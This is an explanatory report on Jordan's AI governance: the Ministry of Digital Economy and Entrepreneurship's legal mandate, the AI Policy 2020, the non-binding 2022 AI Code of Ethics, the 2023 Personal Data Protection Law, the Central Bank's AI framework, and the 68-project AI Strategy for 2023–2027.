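# Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship: its AI Code of Ethics and National AI Strategy

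## What is the Ministry, and how did it come to lead Jordan's AI policy?

The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship (the Ministry, or MoDEE) is the Jordanian government department for telecommunications, information technology, digital government and start-ups. It is based in Amman and led by a cabinet minister. Since 2020 it has also written Jordan's three main documents on artificial intelligence (AI): a general policy (the AI Policy 2020), a set of ethical principles (the National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics of August 2022, or the Code of Ethics), and a plan of 68 projects for 2023–2027 (the AI Strategy).

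The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship inherited responsibility for AI from the older Ministry of Information and Communications Technology (ICT). The ICT ministry's 2018 general policy for its sector already listed AI, alongside blockchain and the Internet of Things, among the technologies Jordan wanted to use. The cabinet approved that policy on 31 March 2019, according to the Ministry's *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2022). Within six weeks, the ICT ministry was renamed the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship.

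### A communications ministry under a new title

On 9 May 2019 King Abdullah II approved a reshuffle of Prime Minister Omar Razzaz's cabinet. The Royal Hashemite Court's *Royal Decree approves reshuffle of PM Razzaz's Cabinet* (2019) lists Mothanna Gharaibeh as Minister of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship. The new portfolio replaced ICT, according to The Jordan Times' *Cabinet reshuffle brings back three portfolios, scraps two*, and Gharaibeh had run the old ministry. According to The National's *Jordan cabinet reshuffle aimed at economic turnaround*, the government said it wanted to bring incubators, investors and young entrepreneurs together, cut red tape, and help Jordanians learn IT skills, particularly outside the capital; its stated reasons did not include AI.

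Royal decrees followed on 18 May, approving the new ministry's by-laws and administrative structure, according to Al Bawaba's *Jordan Gets New Ministries in Cabinet Reshuffle* (2019). The Jordan Times reported that they also transferred the ICT minister's duties and powers to the new minister. Without that transfer, the Ministry would have had trouble citing any statute as the source of its authority, because the law it relies on dates from 1995 and its definitions still name the ICT ministry, even after amendments in 2011.

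Ahmad Hanandeh became minister in October 2020, when Bisher Khasawneh formed a new government, according to the Royal Hashemite Court's *Royal Decree approves new Cabinet headed by PM Khasawneh*. He was in office when the cabinet approved each of the three AI documents. His successor, Sami Smirat (also spelled Smeirat), has been responsible for carrying out most of them. Smirat signed the foreword to the *Digital Innovation Profile* (2026), a study of Jordan's technology sector by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which commissioned it jointly with the Ministry. In the foreword, he listed "policy enforcement gaps" among the barriers that Jordan still has to remove. He was still minister on 19 November 2026, when he announced a package of technology investments, including AI and data centres, on the sidelines of a Jordanian–European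 investment conference, according to Al-Anbat's *وزير الاقتصاد الرقمي يعلن عن حزمة استثمارات تكنولوجية* (2026).

The Directorate of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies, headed by Lama Arabiyat, handles AI within the Ministry. The directorate trains civil servants, assesses how ready government bodies are to use AI, and runs cooperation projects with Japan and the European Union, according to her slide presentation on Jordan's experience with AI, *تجربة الذكاء الاصطناعي في المملكة الأردنية الهاشمية* (Arabiyat, 2026). Because of the Ministry's legal mandate, none of this work involves regulatory tasks such as inspecting companies or ruling on complaints.

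### What the law lets the Ministry do

Article 3 of the Telecommunications Law No. 13 of 1995 gives the Ministry thirteen duties. The important one for AI, in paragraph (d), is to "strengthen the competitive position of the Kingdom internationally" in telecommunications and information technology, in the English text published by the World Intellectual Property Organization. The Ministry cites this paragraph as the legal basis of the Code of Ethics and cites it again at the start of the AI Strategy.

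The Ministry's mandate is to improve Jordan's standing relative to other countries. This allows for work such as writing plans, seeking investors and coordinating other departments, but it doesn't give the Ministry the power to make AI developers apply for a licence, order products off the market, or fine anyone.

Other paragraphs of article 3 widen the Ministry's role without adding such a power. Paragraph (a) has it prepare the general policy for the sector and submit it to the cabinet. Paragraphs (g), (h) and (i) cover research, training and public awareness. Paragraph (k) may be the most useful for AI, since it tells the Ministry to draft information technology laws and present them to the cabinet. The Ministry could well write the first draft of any AI statute, but parliament would have to enact it.

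A separate body, the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, handles licensing. The Commission answers to the Minister, who also recommends candidates for its board, but it has its own legal personality and finances. Its licences cover public telecommunications networks, public telecommunications services and radio frequencies, so a company needs no licence from it to train a model or sell a chatbot. Article 6 also charges the Commission with regulating "information technology services", and the law defines information technology (generating, manipulating and storing information by electronic means) so broadly that AI would fit. One could therefore argue that the Commission might issue instructions to AI providers, but the Ministry did not base its AI documents on that argument.

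A law therefore differs greatly from the Ministry's own documents. Both houses of parliament must approve a Jordanian law and the King must ratify it, and it takes effect through the Official Gazette. It binds everyone and can carry penalties, to which the Telecommunications Law devotes a chapter. The Ministry's policies need only cabinet approval. They work as instructions within government, so a department must answer to the cabinet for ignoring one, but a private company can do so without breaking the law.

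The Code of Ethics also has cabinet approval, but it consists of principles, and the Ministry writes in its introduction that an ethical framework guides people's conscience and conduct "without coercion". It may be slightly more binding on civil servants, since Arabiyat notes that the government circulated it to all institutions for compliance. A strategy is a programme of work with objectives, projects and a timetable. The cabinet approved the AI Strategy to implement the AI Policy 2020, according to Jordan News' *Cabinet approves Jordan’s AI strategy for 2023–2027*. If a project under the strategy runs late, that is an administrative failure that no court would punish.

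The AI Policy 2020 opens with quotations from the general policy of 2018, and the Code of Ethics and the AI Strategy both refer back to the AI Policy 2020. But a cabinet document does not become law when a later one cites it, and the only legal basis for these documents is still a duty to make Jordan competitive.

### The AI Policy 2020

The cabinet approved the policy on 20 December 2020 and ordered that it be circulated to government departments. The Arabic text of the Code of Ethics gives this date, and a report from the same day, Ammon News' *Cabinet passes draft investment law, access-to-information protocols* (2020), supports it. The official English texts instead give February 2020 and December 2022.

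The Ministry's *Jordan Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (2020) has 48 numbered articles. Article 3 defines AI broadly as digital technology that imitates human mental abilities, analyses its surroundings, learns from errors, and predicts, recommends or acts with some autonomy. Article 11 is just as broad. It covers the public and private sectors, international and local organisations, civil society and individuals, provided that they develop AI or provide services that use it, as well as foreign entities that work for the kingdom's benefit. This breadth has little practical effect because the policy has no penalties. The other articles mostly assign tasks to ministries and agencies.

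Article 12 sets eight goals:

1. promote AI in all vital economic sectors;
2. build an enabling environment of laws, regulations and technology;
3. develop digital infrastructure that keeps pace with AI;
4. train Jordanian specialists;
5. strengthen the public sector's own use of AI and its partnerships with companies;
6. increase investment in AI and support Jordanian start-ups;
7. build a system for research and experimentation;
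8. raise public awareness of AI and confidence in it.

In the vision statement in article 10, the government wants Jordan to pursue the advantages of AI while preventing its "potentially negative consequences", but protecting people from harm is not a goal in its own right. This balance is about what one would expect from a ministry with a competitiveness mandate.

Five pillars carry the goals: governance, the legislative and regulatory environment, digital infrastructure, the business and investment environment, and capacity building.

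Articles 14 to 17 provide for a National Ministerial Committee for Artificial Intelligence, which the cabinet forms and the Minister of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship chairs. Its members come from ministries and institutions in data-rich fields such as health, education, finance, energy, transport and justice, and from companies, civil society and universities. The committee's first task is to draw up a general strategic framework for AI in all priority sectors and make recommendations to the cabinet. It also draws up plans for individual sectors, can set up sub-committees for them, proposes incentives and removes obstacles to growth. Its tasks do not include deciding whether a particular AI system is acceptable.

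Article 18 makes the Ministry responsible for monitoring the policy. Each year it must send the committee a report evaluating the policy's progress, with the help of "smart self-assessment tools". It must also review and update the policy at least every four years, so the first review was due by December 2024. The Ministry therefore assesses its own work and reports to a committee under its own minister. The policy does not provide for an outside auditor or require the report to be published.

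The Ministry's *السياسة الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي لسنة 2020* (2020), a second Arabic version on its website that is probably an earlier draft, sets out different arrangements. It names no chair for the committee, has the Ministry report twice a year, requires the Ministry to set up its own AI unit, and gives the committee the job of proposing legislation. The final text makes the Minister the chair, requires one report a year, and omits both the unit and the committee's express task of proposing legislation. The Ministry still has an AI directorate today.

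In article 8 of the policy, the government acknowledged that Jordan had no legislation or regulations on systems that use AI and machine learning, or on data sharing, privacy and algorithmic bias, and called this a key challenge. It responded with a few measures softer than legislation. Under article 19, the Ministry is to study the legislative environment, mainly so that the public sector can make the best use of AI and companies have a reason to adopt it, while data stay secure and private. Article 20 adds a review of government procurement rules, with priority for open-source software and Jordanian start-ups.

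The Code of Ethics originated in Article 21. The government asked the committee to prepare a National Charter on AI Ethics with companies, civil society and universities, covering accountability, transparency in decisions, impartiality and data privacy. The article's stated reason is that concerns about weak accountability, opaque decisions and biased analysis "may slow down the adoption" of AI. This could be a cynical use of ethics to sell AI, or simply an argument that a cabinet with an economic agenda would accept.

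Article 22 comes closest to a safety rule. Government bodies must assess the risks AI systems pose to privacy, and the risks of racial discrimination, data breaches and job losses. They must report these risks to the Ministry, which examines them and discusses countermeasures with the committee. In the English version, agencies "must aim to assess" the risks, while the Arabic version, the Ministry's *السياسة الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي 2020* (2020), requires them to assess the risks and work out how to prepare for and limit them. Neither version sets a deadline, a reporting form or a threshold of seriousness, and neither places these duties on private companies.

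Article 23 requires the Ministry to establish a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where officials can test an AI application and evaluate its output before putting it to general use. Its stated purpose is to help government bodies get past regulations that hold AI back because the data and decisions are sensitive, whereas sandboxes elsewhere often let private firms try products under relaxed rules. The article does not specify which rules the Ministry could relax. The Ministry cannot suspend a statute by itself, so it would presumably need the consent of the authority that administers the rule.

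**Infrastructure and skills.** Articles 24 to 31 cover fast networks, cloud platforms and, above all, data. The Ministry is to run shared data stores and set the terms of access, and agencies are to open more of their data to the public. Article 28 requires any processing of personal data to comply with the Personal Data Protection Law "once enacted", but the law was not enacted until 2023. Articles 41 to 48, on capacity building, range from school mathematics and programming to a fellowship that would let civil servants work temporarily in private companies. They also assign a skills council to report every year on the skills employers will want.

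Much of the business and investment pillar is ordinary industrial policy: tax exemptions, research grants, priority for AI firms in government tenders, and regional research centres, for instance for agriculture in the north and for energy and water in the south. More unusually, articles 35 to 37 require the Ministry to sort AI companies into classes, partly by whether they comply with the ethics charter, and a company's class determines which incentives it can get. A firm that disregarded the charter would not be fined, but it could lose a tax break. Article 40 requires the Ministry to set rules for monitoring and accountability when the state adopts AI through partnerships with companies. Together, these articles are the closest the policy comes to putting pressure on private developers, and that pressure would work only on those that want government money or contracts.

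## What does the Code of Ethics ask for, and which rules on AI are binding?

The Code of Ethics is the ethics charter that the AI Policy 2020 called for, but companies don't have to follow it. Jordan's binding rules on AI come mainly from the Personal Data Protection Law of 2023, which doesn't mention AI but applies whenever an AI system handles information about identifiable people.

### How the Ministry wrote the Code

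A technical committee drafted the Code. The Ministry chaired it, and its members came from government, companies, civil society and universities, according to the Government of Jordan's *MODEE presents the draft of the national charter*. The committee was at work by December 2021, according to Ammon News' *Ministry to draft national charter for ethics of artificial intelligence technology* (2021). The Ministry announced the draft on LinkedIn on 9 February 2022 and accepted public comments until 1 March, according to DataGuidance's *Jordan*. The cabinet approved the final text on 3 August 2022, according to Digital Watch's *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics of Jordan*. It sent the Code to public bodies at the same session, according to TRENDS MENA's *Jordan approves charter for Artificial Intelligence ethics*.

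The committee drew on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. All 193 member states, including Jordan, adopted it in November 2021. Although the Code is not itself legislation, the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship notes in it that UNESCO wants each country to take the legislative measures needed to put the principles into practice.

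The Code's other declared source is "human and religious values, customs and traditions of the Jordanian society". The Code doesn't specify which religious values, and none of its eight principles is recognisably religious. Local concerns are easier to see in the attention to security. The Ministry lists security authorities among the bodies that helped prepare the Code, and its list of risks includes false information that threatens the stability of society. The Ministry also wanted the Code to improve Jordan's standing in international measurements of AI readiness.

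### The eight principles

The Code covers developers, operators, users and investors, in the public and private sectors, inside and outside Jordan.

| Principle | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Humanity and society | Respect human rights, allow human intervention in AI decisions, and never use AI to manipulate people's thinking |
| Inclusiveness and justice | Use diverse data, keep social prejudices out of AI systems, and make AI affordable and accessible, including to people with disabilities |
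| Privacy and data | Follow data laws, obtain consent, check data quality, and avoid intrusive tracking |
| Transparency | Explain systems simply, open channels where people can ask about decisions, and disclose accuracy and error rates |
| Responsibility and accountability | Assign roles, handle complaints without delay, repair harm, and keep system logs and audit files |
| Reliability | Document development, test systems before release, review them regularly, and set up automatic fault alerts |
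| Integrity and non-fakeness | Avoid exaggerating what AI can do, and avoid monopolies over AI and data |
| Environment and sustainability | Avoid wasting energy and reduce carbon emissions |

The English version of the rule on human intervention is garbled and seems to give the right to the AI. In the Arabic, the right belongs to the person, who should not be forced to submit to an AI system's decisions without a right to human intervention. This is weaker than a ban on automated decisions, since an agency could probably let software decide every case as long as an official could step in when someone objected. The Code does not specify how quickly the official must act or whether the official must be able to reverse the result.

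The Code places responsibility for damage on the natural persons involved (human beings, as opposed to companies), not on the technical system. An official therefore couldn't excuse a bad decision by blaming the computer. It's harder to say which person should be held responsible when one team collected the data, a contractor trained the model and a manager chose to use it. The logs and audit files would help an investigator find out. Another clause says institutions should be accountable too.

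In the Arabic text, the principle of "non-fakeness" forbids people to distort or inflate the capabilities of AI for profit or reputation, but it has no rule on fabricated images, voices or video. The nearest protection is under privacy, where the Code forbids using AI outputs to defame or blackmail people. The Code also does not require anyone to label machine-written text or tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, perhaps because the cabinet approved it almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

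The Code does include such a duty for the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting heavily in 2022. Operators should disclose whether a machine or a human controls an avatar (the figure that represents someone in a virtual world). Users should have control over their personal data and be able to leave at any time, and automated monitoring should keep children safe. The Code urges great caution because there are too few studies of the metaverse's effects on mental health, and it acknowledges that the law governing the metaverse is unclear. It might have been better to apply the rule on avatars to AI in general.

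The chapter on research asks scientists, before they publish, to assess the risks of their work to human life and consider how to limit its long-term misuse. It also asks them to use data that represent the real world, work in multidisciplinary teams and share their source code. These demands can conflict. The Code lists extremist groups using AI to develop weapons as a risk, but it has no rule for how a researcher whose source code could help such groups should choose between sharing it and limiting its misuse.

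### An example: a refused benefit

Suppose a government agency uses AI to decide which families receive a monthly cash benefit. Under the Code, it should first name the people responsible for the system, document how they developed it, and check that the data are accurate and represent the families who will apply. It should then test the system against clear criteria. The Code sets no minimum standard, so the agency would choose its own.

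When the system goes into use, the agency should explain in plain language how it works and disclose its accuracy and error rates. Both figures matter. If 10,000 families apply, 6,000 are eligible, and the system's only errors are refusing 300 eligible families, its overall accuracy is 97%, but it has wrongly refused one in twenty eligible families.

Now take a woman who lost her job last year. A database still contains her old salary, and the system refuses her claim. Under the Code, she should be able to:

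1. ask for an explanation and learn that the system counted the salary;
2. ask for an official to intervene;
3. make a complaint through a simple procedure, which the agency must deal with promptly;
4. have the agency correct the effects of the error, especially if she has suffered serious material harm.

The agency should be able to tell from its logs which record the system used. It should also look for other families with the same problem, since the Code calls for regular reviews and for tools that detect and fix errors.

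All of this depends on whether the agency has set up the procedures. If it ignores her, she has no deadline to invoke under the Code and no appeal body that can order payment. The Ministry recommends in the Code that it open its own channels for complaints about AI ethics, assess the damage and take "appropriate measures", which it doesn't define. She would have to rely on a law to get a remedy that the agency could not refuse. She could challenge the refusal in Jordan's administrative courts, as with any other government decision, or complain that the agency had misused her data.

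### Incentives in place of penalties

The Ministry relies on conscience and reputation to get companies to follow the Code. It encourages them to adopt the Code internally, appoint an official to monitor compliance, assess the risks of their systems, and advertise their adoption of it as a "marketing feature". It suggests awards or accreditation, with the King Abdullah II Award for Excellence as a model, and says adopters could benefit from future privileges for AI institutions. These incentives fit with the company classification in article 35 of the AI Policy 2020.

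The complaints channel could be the most useful of these measures because it would give the Ministry evidence from people AI has harmed. But the Code only recommends the channel, in a closing list, with no start date, procedure or budget, and the cabinet did not create it by approving the Code. The Code also does not require anyone to check a company's statement that it has adopted the principles.

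The Ministry argues in the introduction that an ethical framework can have more influence than laws because it works through awareness and self-restraint, but offers no evidence. The Jordan Times' *CBJ sets the standard for smart finance*, an opinion piece about separate AI rules for banks, makes a more practical argument for flexible rules. It says that AI develops faster than legislation, and that unclear terms in the European Union's AI Act leave companies unsure of their duties, which is particularly costly for start-ups. A country that wants to attract small AI companies has good reason to worry about this.

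The main objection, also from the same piece, is that institutions may treat a regulator's guidelines as mere recommendations if it has no sanctions. This applies even more to the Code, because banks at least have a supervisor that can assess their compliance. The Code's incentives mostly influence companies that want a good reputation or government support, and would do little about a careless company that wants neither.

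A government agency could make the Code's demands legally binding on an AI supplier by writing them into its contract, which could require, for instance, logs, tests and published error rates. This would bind only that supplier, and the Code itself would remain voluntary.

### The Personal Data Protection Law

Jordan issued the Personal Data Protection Law on 17 September 2023. It took effect on 17 March 2024, and organisations that already handled personal data had until 17 March 2025 to comply fully, according to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's slides, *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025). The official text, the ministry's *Personal Data Protection Law No. (24) of 2023* (2023), covers data that organisations collected before or after the law. It does not apply to people who process their own data for personal purposes.

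**Consent and its exceptions.** An organisation needs a person's prior consent to process his or her data, unless the law permits otherwise. Consent must be explicit, documented, and specific about purpose and duration. Article 6 then lists ten situations in which an organisation needs neither to obtain consent nor to inform the person. They include:

- processing by a public body, or its contractor, as far as its legal duties require;
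- medical care and the protection of life;
- the prevention, detection and prosecution of crime;
- work by banks and other firms under the Central Bank's supervision, as the Central Bank determines;
- scientific research that does not aim at a decision about a particular person;
- statistics, national security and the public interest;
- data that the person has made available to the public.

These exceptions cover much of what AI is used for. A developer could apparently collect people's public social media posts to train a model without asking or telling them. The term "public interest" is broad enough that a government body could argue it covers many new projects.

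Data processing that is exempt from consent must still comply with article 7, which requires all processing to have a legitimate and specific purpose, use accurate and up-to-date data, and neither harm people nor prejudice their rights. The article contains no exemption for public bodies. The woman with the outdated salary record would therefore have a reasonable legal argument, even though the agency never needed her consent. She could complain to the regulator, or sue for compensation if the violation had caused her a loss.

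The law defines profiling as automated processing that identifies a person's trends, preferences, choices or behaviour. People can object to processing or profiling that is unnecessary for the original purpose, excessive, discriminatory, prejudicial or unlawful. Organisations must inform people about profiling before they begin, unless an exception applies.

But the law gives people no specific rights over automated decisions, such as a right to have a human review a refusal or to learn why a model reached it, although the Code of Ethics recommends both. A system that checks income against a threshold might not count as profiling, because it doesn't try to work out anyone's preferences or behaviour. The right to object is also subject to article 6, so it's uncertain how far someone could use it against a public body.

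**Penalties.** The regulator must first warn an offender and set a period for correction. If the offender does nothing, the regulator can suspend or revoke its licence, or fine it up to 500 dinars (about $700) per day of violation. Total fines cannot exceed 3% of the offender's revenue in the previous financial year. At the maximum rate, a full year of violation would cost 182,500 dinars (about $257,000), which is below the 3% limit for any company with annual revenue above roughly 6.1 million dinars. A very large company could afford to pay that amount.

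Separately, violators face a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 dinars, which doubles for a repeat offence. After a final conviction, a court may also order the data in the case destroyed or the database deleted. Losing the data could hurt an AI company more than the fine, though the law does not specify whether a court could order the deletion of a model trained on it.

Two bodies regulate personal data protection. The Personal Data Protection Directorate, a unit inside the Ministry, monitors compliance, investigates complaints and recommends action. The Personal Data Protection Council issues licences and decides on penalties. Its eleven members are the Minister of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship (chair), the Information Commissioner (vice-chair), the Commissioner General for Human Rights, the head of the National Cybersecurity Centre, a Central Bank representative, two representatives of the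 security agencies, and four cabinet-appointed experts.

The regulator is therefore not independent of the Ministry. If someone complained about one of the Ministry's digital services, the Ministry's staff would investigate and the Minister would chair the body that ruled on their findings. The law does not require the Minister to step aside. The human rights and information commissioners provide some outside scrutiny, but they have only two of the eleven votes. The Ministry also has a mandate to promote the technology sector, so it may be reluctant to punish the companies it is trying to attract.

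Preparations for enforcement ran late. Organisations must appoint a data protection officer if, for example, they process sensitive or financial data. On 27 February 2025, 18 days before the deadline for full compliance, the Ministry's criteria for approving these officers were still in draft. The Directorate must report on its work every year to the Council, which approves the report and sends it to the cabinet. The report would be the natural place for figures on complaints, warnings and fines, but the law doesn't require the government to publish it.

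### Rules for banks, and the lack of a general AI law

The Central Bank of Jordan announced a separate AI framework for banks in August 2025, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Central Bank of Jordan Issues Regulatory Framework for AI Integration* (2025). The central bank's steering committee on AI and emerging technologies developed it, according to Middle East AI News' *Jordan Central Bank issues AI regulatory framework*.

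The framework sorts AI systems into low, medium and high risk, according to The Jordan Times. A chatbot that answers routine questions needs little supervision, while automated credit scoring needs strict oversight and continuous review. Customers can opt out of automated systems and receive clear explanations of AI-driven decisions. On paper, a person refused a loan by a bank's software is therefore better protected than one refused a benefit by a government agency's software.

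It's less certain that the framework is fully binding on banks in law. Middle East AI News calls it both regulations and guidelines, and The Jordan Times notes that it lacks enforceable financial penalties. Banks may well follow it anyway, since the Central Bank supervises the rest of their business. The framework was still current in September 2026, when Ammon News' *Not a FinTech Conference — but a project for the future* (2026) described it as a source of governance principles for the sector.

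A Central Bank decision on data processing is more clearly binding. *Cybersecurity regulation in Jordan*, RegAlert's tracker of financial regulation, lists it as issued and effective on 7 August 2025 for all the firms the bank regulates. The decision fills a gap left by parliament. In August 2023 the Lower House accepted Senate amendments that let these firms process and transfer personal data without informing the people concerned, according to The Jordan Times' *Lower House approves personal data protection bill after Senate amendments* (2023). The Central Bank therefore sets many of the data rules that apply to AI in finance.

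No comparable set of AI rules covers hospitals, employers or schools. The title of a June 2026 opinion article on the news site Jo24 describes AI as a gap in Jordanian legislation that needs fixing. The government has continued to deal with particular problems through administrative instructions. In July 2026 it issued a circular on using AI tools with national emblems, flags and sovereign symbols, according to the news site Khaberni.

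## What does the 2023–2027 AI Strategy set out to do?

The AI Strategy is a plan to make Jordan a regional leader in AI by the end of 2027, mostly by using AI in public services. Of its 68 projects, 41 apply AI to a particular sector, such as health or energy, and three deal with law and ethics.

### How the Ministry wrote it

The Ministry presented a draft of the strategy for public consultation on 7 August 2022, four days after the cabinet approved the Code of Ethics, according to The Jordan Times' *Digital Economy Ministry presents draft of national AI strategy* (2022). Experts from the European Union and two United Nations bodies, UNIDO (which promotes industrial development) and ESCWA (the regional commission for Western Asia), helped prepare it. The Ministry also consulted companies, universities, civil society and security bodies, according to the Government of Jordan's *The ministry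 of digital economy Entrepreneurship presents the draft Jordanian strategy*.

The cabinet approved the strategy in October. Jordan News reported that the cabinet wanted all ministries and government institutions to carry it out. Prime Minister Bisher Khasawneh launched the strategy alongside Hanandeh and Princess Sumayya bint Al Hasan on 17 November at the MENA ICT Forum, a regional technology conference in Sweimeh, according to UNIDO's *Jordan presents its AI Strategy and Implementation Roadmap* (2022).

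### What the Ministry found at the start

The Ministry held interviews and workshops with national institutions and sorted the results into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Its *Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Plan 2023-2027* lists several weaknesses. No central government body oversaw AI research and development. The data in government databases were not ready for use, and there was no catalogue of the data held by public and private institutions. The government also lacked equipment for building AI systems, start-ups had little money and waited a long time for licences, and universities neglected practical work.

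The threats are harder for a technology ministry to fix. They include limited government funding for information technology, slow lawmaking, constant changes in government priorities, high taxes and fees, and the emigration of skilled Jordanians. The Ministry also lists insufficient commitment to AI ethics.

It gives these starting figures:

- 897 research papers on AI between 2017 and 2022;
- 584 AI researchers;
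- 20 universities with AI degree programmes, and about 3,000 students on them;
- more than 75 companies working in AI.

The research figures come from OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and from Scopus, a database of academic publications. They amount to about one and a half papers per researcher over the period. The Ministry still considers the supply of researchers a strength, and sees the problem as weak cooperation between researchers and the sectors that could use their work.

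The 2023–2027 AI Strategy calls AI a key factor in solving unemployment and narrowing the gap between rich and poor, but doesn't explain how AI would do either. Its list of risks at the end includes the loss of traditional jobs.

### Five objectives and 68 projects

The strategy has five objectives, plus a group of projects for measuring progress. Each project has a numbered card, and the numbers show how the Ministry grouped the projects.

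| Purpose | Cards | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring progress and readiness | 1–3 | 3 |
| Objective 1: skills and expertise | 4–10 | 7 |
| Objective 2: research and development | 11–15 | 5 |
| Objective 3: investment and start-ups | 16–24 | 9 |
| Objective 4: laws, regulation and ethics | 25–27 | 3 |
| Objective 5: AI in the public sector and priority sectors | 28–68 | 41 |

The 41 applications make up 60% of the projects. They cover twelve sectors: health, education, energy, water, agriculture, smart cities, transport, digital government services, labour, finance, communications and cybersecurity. The Ministry chose them for their effect on people's daily lives and because they were likely to be finished. It also considered whether data and experts were available, whether the sector wanted the project, and whether the project fitted national goals. The criteria don't include how much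 harm a system could do if it went wrong.

The count suggests that the Ministry cared most about visible improvements to services. It is only a rough guide, though, because a card can describe anything from a reminder in a phone app to a group of new research centres. Spending would be a better guide, but cards 1 to 39 give no costs.

The Ministry scheduled its review of AI legislation and its system for monitoring compliance with AI ethics for 2025–2026. Several applications were due to start earlier, including one that evaluates teachers (2024). The Ministry therefore planned to use AI on people before checking whether the law was adequate.

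### What the project cards contain

The English edition omits the cards, but they are in the Arabic edition, the Ministry's *الاستراتيجية الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي والخطة التنفيذية 2023-2027*. Each one names the responsible bodies, a period and a measure of success. This is a selection:

| Card | Project | Responsible bodies | Period | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI awareness for civil servants | The Ministry, with partners such as the Institute of Public Administration | 2023–2024 | 3,000 employees a year (proposed) |
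| 6 | AI in school computing lessons | The Ministry, the Ministry of Education and the national curriculum centre | 2023–2025 | New curricula for grades 7–12 |
| 10 | AI training for recent graduates | The Ministry and partners | 2023–2027 | 150 trainees a year (proposed) |
| 13 | AI research centres | Ministry of Higher Education and universities | 2026–2027 | Number of centres |
| 26 | Monitoring compliance with AI ethics | The Ministry | 2025–2026 | A working system |
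| 34 | Classifying illnesses from X-rays | Ministry of Health and the health technology company Hakeem | 2025 | To be set at the start |
| 37 | Evaluating teachers by their students' results | Ministry of Education | 2024–2026 | Student achievement and teacher performance |
| 38 | Forecasting electricity demand | Ministry of Energy and the National Electric Power Company | 2025–2027 | More accurate forecasts |

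**Health.** The projects on the health cards are among the most cautiously planned. For the X-ray project, the Ministry of Health would first study how accurate and sensitive the models are, and would use them only after showing that they work. The aim is to send fewer patients for CT or MRI scans, reserving those scans for people who need them. The project in Card 35 would predict how long emergency patients will wait, based on crowding, the other patients' conditions and the staff on duty, and would order the queue by medical need. It would begin with a study of the models' accuracy, followed by a trial at selected sites and, if the trial succeeds, use everywhere.

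**Education.** The education cards have no such stages, although the systems could affect people's careers and schooling. Card 37 measures teachers' performance by their students' results, broken down by subject and grade, and compares results at levels from the school to the whole country. A teacher in a poor district could get a low score because of the students' circumstances, and the card includes no adjustment for this and no way to appeal.

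Card 36 would combine school records with civil registration data to predict how many children will enrol and where. It would also use information about students' siblings to predict which students may stop attending because of their families' economic circumstances. A school could use this prediction to offer help early or as a reason to give up on a child, and the card doesn't specify what officials should do with it.

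**Government services.** Several of these projects add functions to Sanad, the government's app for digital services. Card 30 would add reminders to renew a licence or file taxes, which probably don't require AI. Card 31, which is more ambitious, would add a text and voice chatbot that draws on the national registry, fills in forms automatically and improves with use. The Ministry scheduled the chatbot for 2025–2026.

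**Energy.** Card 38 would forecast daily electricity demand, taking the weather into account, so that the control centre south of Amman could decide which power sources to run. Card 39 would forecast fuel use by region and estimate the stocks at private filling stations that have no sensors. These seem like good uses of AI because officials can compare each forecast with what happened, and an error is unlikely to single out one person.

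Card 16 revives the AI Policy 2020's idea of sorting AI companies into classes. The Ministry and its partners would write the criteria in 2024–2025, and tax breaks, investment incentives and priority in government tenders would follow in 2026–2027 under card 18. Card 16 gives competitiveness as the purpose and doesn't mention the Code of Ethics. If the final criteria also leave out the Code, companies will lose their main financial incentive to follow it.

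An innovation lab (card 22), also due in the plan's last two years, 2026–2027, would give entrepreneurs a test environment and access to data under agreements with the data's owners. This would address one of the weaknesses the Ministry found.

**Law and ethics.** Card 25 is a publicity campaign for the Code of Ethics. Card 26, the monitoring system, could matter more, because the Code itself provides for no inspections and the system would cover both public bodies and companies. But its description only repeats the title, without specifying what evidence the Ministry would collect, whether companies would have to supply it, or what would happen to an organisation that failed to comply. Card 27 has the Ministry review the laws that affect AI and, if necessary, draw up a plan to amend them. It measures success by the numbers of laws reviewed and updated, so the Ministry could score well without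 closing the most important gaps.

### The six targets

The Ministry also set six targets for the strategy as a whole:

1. 30% more AI researchers and published papers;
2. more investment, and 50 new AI start-ups;
3. 15,000 people trained in AI skills;
4. greater awareness of AI in 50 government institutions;
5. a 20% improvement in the Government AI Readiness Index, the yearly ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights;
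6. 25 government projects that use AI to solve national challenges.

Most of these targets are easy to count but leave room for interpretation. For research, the Ministry planned to measure a new baseline under card 2. If it used the strategy's figures instead, the target would be about 760 researchers and 1,170 papers. The research centres, due in 2026–2027, would come too late to contribute much. The investment target has no amount, so the 50 start-ups are the only part anyone can check.

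The strategy's target of 15,000 trainees is open to anyone, but *AI projects*, the Ministry's later announcement of a training project, limits it to government employees. Card 5 proposes training 3,000 employees a year, which adds up to 15,000 over five years, so the Ministry may have meant civil servants from the start. But training them does little to keep specialists from emigrating, and the card for recent graduates would reach only 750 people in five years.

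The readiness target could refer to Jordan's score or its rank. In 2021 Jordan scored 44.38 out of 100 and ranked 80th of 160 countries. A 20% improvement would mean a score of about 53 or a rank of 64th. According to a Ministry brochure, Jordan ranked 63rd in December 2022, so by rank it met the target before the strategy's first year began.

The sixth target looks modest, since the government could drop 16 of the 41 applications and still reach 25. It's also unclear whether a project counts once a ministry has tested a model or only once the public can use the service.

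### Who supervises the strategy

In place of the ministerial committee in the AI Policy 2020, the AI Strategy has this chain of supervision:

- A new unit in the Ministry supervises all the projects directly, follows up with donors and writes regular reports.
- The National Council for Entrepreneurship, which the cabinet formed in January 2022, receives the unit's reports, follows the strategy nationally and reports to the cabinet.
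- A steering committee of government, business and university representatives gives advice.

The Ministry was also to automate the tracking of projects, so that the system would produce regular progress reports (card 1).

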